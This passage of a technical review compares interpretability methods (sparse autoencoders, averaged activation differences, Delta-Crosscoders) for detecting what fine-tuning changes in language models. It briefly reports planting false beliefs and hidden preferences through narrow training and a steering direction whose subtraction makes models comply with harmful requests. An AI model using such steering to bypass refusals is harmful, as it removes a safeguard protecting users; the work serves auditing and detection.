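| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The numbers are average cosine similarities with the model before fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction. Both kinds of result can be correct. For example, suppose SFT changes an activation from $(10, 1, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 1)$, where the first coordinate is large on every token, the second represents French, and the third represents German. The model has switched from French to German, but the cosine similarity is still $100/101$, or 0.99, because the large first coordinate dominates. The SAE subtracts the typical activation,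 $b_{\mathrm{dec}} = (10, 0, 0)$, and gives the features $(1, 0)$ before SFT and $(0, 1)$ after, which have a cosine similarity of zero.

A cosine of 0.96 also reflects a bigger change than it may seem. If two vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times as long as either vector. That is 9% of the vector's length for a cosine of 0.996, but 28% for 0.960. The raw activations in layer 22 had therefore already changed noticeably. Comparing the activations for two unrelated sentences in the original model would help interpret these numbers. If their cosine were around 0.95, a value of 0.96 after SFT would not indicate stability.

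### Whether the SAE exaggerates the difference

An SAE fitted to the original model can make a small change look large, partly because of its thresholds. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and SFT lowers its input from 1.02 to 0.98, its activation drops from 1.02 to zero, although the input has changed by only 4%.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain features with similar meanings and directions. If SFT shifts an activation slightly, one feature may turn off and a close neighbour turn on. The cosine between the feature activations before and after SFT is then zero. But if the two features' directions are 20 degrees apart, the vectors they contribute have a cosine of 0.94, and the switch might barely affect later layers. Chopra reports the same pattern for dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features, which suggests that close neighbours aren't the whole explanation.

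On the logical relations task, the similarity of features in layer 22 fell to 0.74 after fine-tuning on only 400 examples and to 0.56 after 2,000. SFT may change important features very quickly, or the measure may be very sensitive. Chopra doesn't report a control that would separate these possibilities. A good control would add random changes to the original activations, matched in size to the changes from SFT, and recompute the features. If random changes also lowered the similarity to about 0.56, the drop would be weak evidence about the effect of SFT. Comparing the reconstructions $\hat{h}$ before and after SFT would show how much of the drop comes from switches between near-equivalent features.

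A fixed SAE can also miss changes, because any direction that SFT creates and the dictionary lacks ends up in the reconstruction error. It is still unclear how well SAEs carry over to fine-tuned models. Chopra cites a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues for the fragility of SAEs after fine-tuning, while Du and colleagues cite the same post for the ability of SAEs to reconstruct an instruct model's activations. The post's title, "SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models", fits Du and colleagues' description better.

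Chopra also concluded that training a model to refuse harmful requests affects early layers more than other kinds of SFT do. Refusal training disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, whereas the other tasks disrupted at least as many in layer 22 as in layer 7. To get these counts, Chopra found the main directions in which activations had changed, selected those that switched unusually many features on or off, and kept the ten most affected features for each. The counts are therefore ten times the number of directions selected, which was three in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosine similarities show more change in layer 22 than in layer 7 for refusal training, as for the other tasks.

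The finding that SFT disrupts features unrelated to the task rests on the same small numbers. After training on logical relations, four of the ten affected features in layer 22 (40%) were for computer code.

### Readable traces of narrow training data

Comparing activations one token at a time can also hide a small change that occurs on every token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such changes by averaging. They ran a model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and computed the average difference at each of the first five positions $j$:

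$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\mathrm{original}}_{n,j}\right).$$

Averaging over many samples makes even a weak shift detectable. Suppose that fine-tuning on recipes moves every activation by 0.1 along a direction that represents baking, and that other changes along this direction vary randomly between samples with a standard deviation of 1. In a single sample, the shift is too small to distinguish from the noise. Over 10,000 samples, the standard error of the mean is 0.01, a tenth of the shift. If the activations have a length of 10, the shift alone would leave the cosine similarity between the original and shifted activations at 0.9999 or higher.

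The researchers interpreted these average differences by decoding them into tokens and by adding a scaled-up version to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One model had been trained on false claims about baking. Its difference decoded to words such as "culinary", and when the researchers added it to the activations, the model answered a request for a joke with a baking method. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference decoded to "cat" and "kitty".

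They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An agent based on GPT-5 received the decoded tokens and altered answers, and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that saw only the models' ordinary answers did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Language models graded the agents' descriptions, but changing the grader made little difference to the results.

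To test whether the shift reduced loss on the fine-tuning data, Minder and colleagues replaced each activation's component along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. This increased the loss on that data in all three models. In two of them, it also reduced the loss on ordinary text. These models seem to have overfitted, representing the subject of their training data even where it was irrelevant.

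### Narrow data or the kind of training

Twenty of the 33 models had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, which resemble CPT data in form. Most of the others had gone through ordinary SFT on conversations, such as bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. Both groups showed clear traces, so fine-tuning can leave a trace even when the data doesn't consist of prompts and answers. Minder and colleagues report a weaker trace after fine-tuning on a moderately narrow domain, and little or no trace after broad chat tuning. These comparisons suggest that the breadth of the data matters more than its form, although the runs also differed in other ways.

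Their mixing experiment tests this more directly because it varies the breadth while keeping the form the same. They trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact, mixed with 0 to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the agents could no longer reliably identify the general aim of the training. With 80,000, adding the average difference to a model's activations barely affected the subject of its answers, though some relevant words still appeared when the researchers decoded the difference in a Qwen model.

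The added text lengthened training but weakened the trace, so the total amount of training can't explain the trace. However, the models also learned the false facts less well when the data were mixed. This was most obvious in the Llama model, whose trace disappeared with only 4,000 added samples. Using fewer synthetic documents also reduced both the trace and the learning. Mixing may therefore weaken the trace partly by weakening learning. Comparing a mixed and an unmixed model that had learned the facts equally well would remove this confound.

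The trace of narrow fine-tuning can also dominate the effects of earlier training. The researchers repeated the analysis for ten fine-tuned chat models using the pretrained base model as the starting point, so the difference also included all of the chat tuning. The agent's grades did not change significantly. Comparing a base model with a chat model that was later fine-tuned on a narrow topic could therefore mostly reveal that topic.

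In the translation study, CPT used varied web text and SFT used only translations. If the breadth of the training data determines how readable the average shift is, SFT might have left the more readable shift in Llama-2-7B, even though the map of crucial heads changed more after CPT. Researchers could test this by computing the average difference for both models on the same web text. Chopra's analysis of the main directions of change wouldn't detect such a shift, because it subtracts the average change first.

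### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders avoid the problem of applying one model's SAE to another by learning a single dictionary for both. A crosscoder reads the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same token, $x^{\mathrm{o}}$ and $x^{\mathrm{f}}$, and computes one set of features:

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_e^{\mathrm{o}}x^{\mathrm{o}} + W_e^{\mathrm{f}}x^{\mathrm{f}}\right)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^{\mathrm{o}} = W_d^{\mathrm{o}}z, \qquad \hat{x}^{\mathrm{f}} = W_d^{\mathrm{f}}z .$$

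BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $i$ has two output vectors, $d_i^{\mathrm{o}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{f}}$, one for each model. Comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{f}}\|}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{o}}\| + \|d_i^{\mathrm{f}}\|} .$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests that it exists only in the fine-tuned model.

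This ratio can produce false positives. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, cite two causes that earlier researchers found in crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the active features instead of limiting their number. One cause is shrinkage, in which the penalty makes a weak output vector too short. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 when active and should contribute a vector of length 0.4 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned one. With a penalty equal to the length $d$ of the output vector, training minimises $(0.4-d)^2 + d$ for the original model and $(2-d)^2 + d$ for the fine-tuned one. The best lengths are 0 and 1.5. The feature therefore seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model, although it is also present in the original at a fifth of the strength.

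Decoupling splits a feature shared by both models into two that can each look exclusive to one model. A shared feature with an output vector of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 2, and so does a pair of separate features that each have an output vector of length 1 in one model and zero in the other. The crosscoder's penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. BatchTopK makes decoupling less likely because it limits the number of active features, and the pair counts as two of them instead of one.

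Crosscoders can also miss real changes. They learn to reconstruct activations, so most of their features represent whatever is common. A change that occurs on one token in a thousand, and makes up 1% of the activation's squared length there, accounts for about 0.001% of the total squared length across all tokens. Kassem and colleagues found that standard crosscoders often missed the effects of narrow fine-tuning for this reason.

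### The Delta-Crosscoder

Their alternative adds a loss for the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \left\| (x^{\mathrm{f}} - x^{\mathrm{o}}) - (W_d^{\mathrm{f}} - W_d^{\mathrm{o}})\begin{bmatrix}0 \\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix} \right\|^2 .$$

The method reserves a fifth of the features for what the models share. The zero in the formula excludes these from the new loss, so only the remaining features, $z_\Delta$, can explain the difference. The training data also include prompts with answers from the original model and others with answers from the fine-tuned model. Both models process all of these texts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more likely to appear.

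Kassem and colleagues tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same types that Minder and colleagues used. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme length ratios. They inspected the texts that activated each feature most, and added or subtracted its direction while the model answered unrelated questions. They found at least one feature with a relevant causal effect in each of the ten models. They found such a feature in only six models when they used a crosscoder with reserved shared features but without the new loss, and in four or five when they used standard BatchTopK crosscoders.

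Some of these directions also worked in the original model, before fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction. Its later layers could therefore already use the signal, as in the earlier refusal experiments, but this doesn't mean that the original model ever produced the signal itself.

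In models fine-tuned on harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues also found a feature that controlled refusal. Adding it made both the original and fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, while subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This may be consistent with the change in refusal direction that Du and colleagues reported, because they compared pretrained base models with chat models, whereas Kassem and colleagues' models had already been chat-tuned before the narrow training.

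The claim of a low false-positive rate is less convincing. Kassem and colleagues count it as a false positive when a method finds no relevant feature in a model, but that is a miss. They also write that usually only the top-ranked of the three features had a causal effect, so an extreme length ratio is often not enough to identify a relevant feature. The method's results are credible because of the causal tests.

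As a control, they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length ratios all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false exclusive features. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations, which leaves no difference for the new loss to fit. A harder control would compare two models whose weights differ for unimportant reasons, such as copies fine-tuned on the same data in a different order. Researchers would need a control like this before using crosscoders to compare CPT with SFT.
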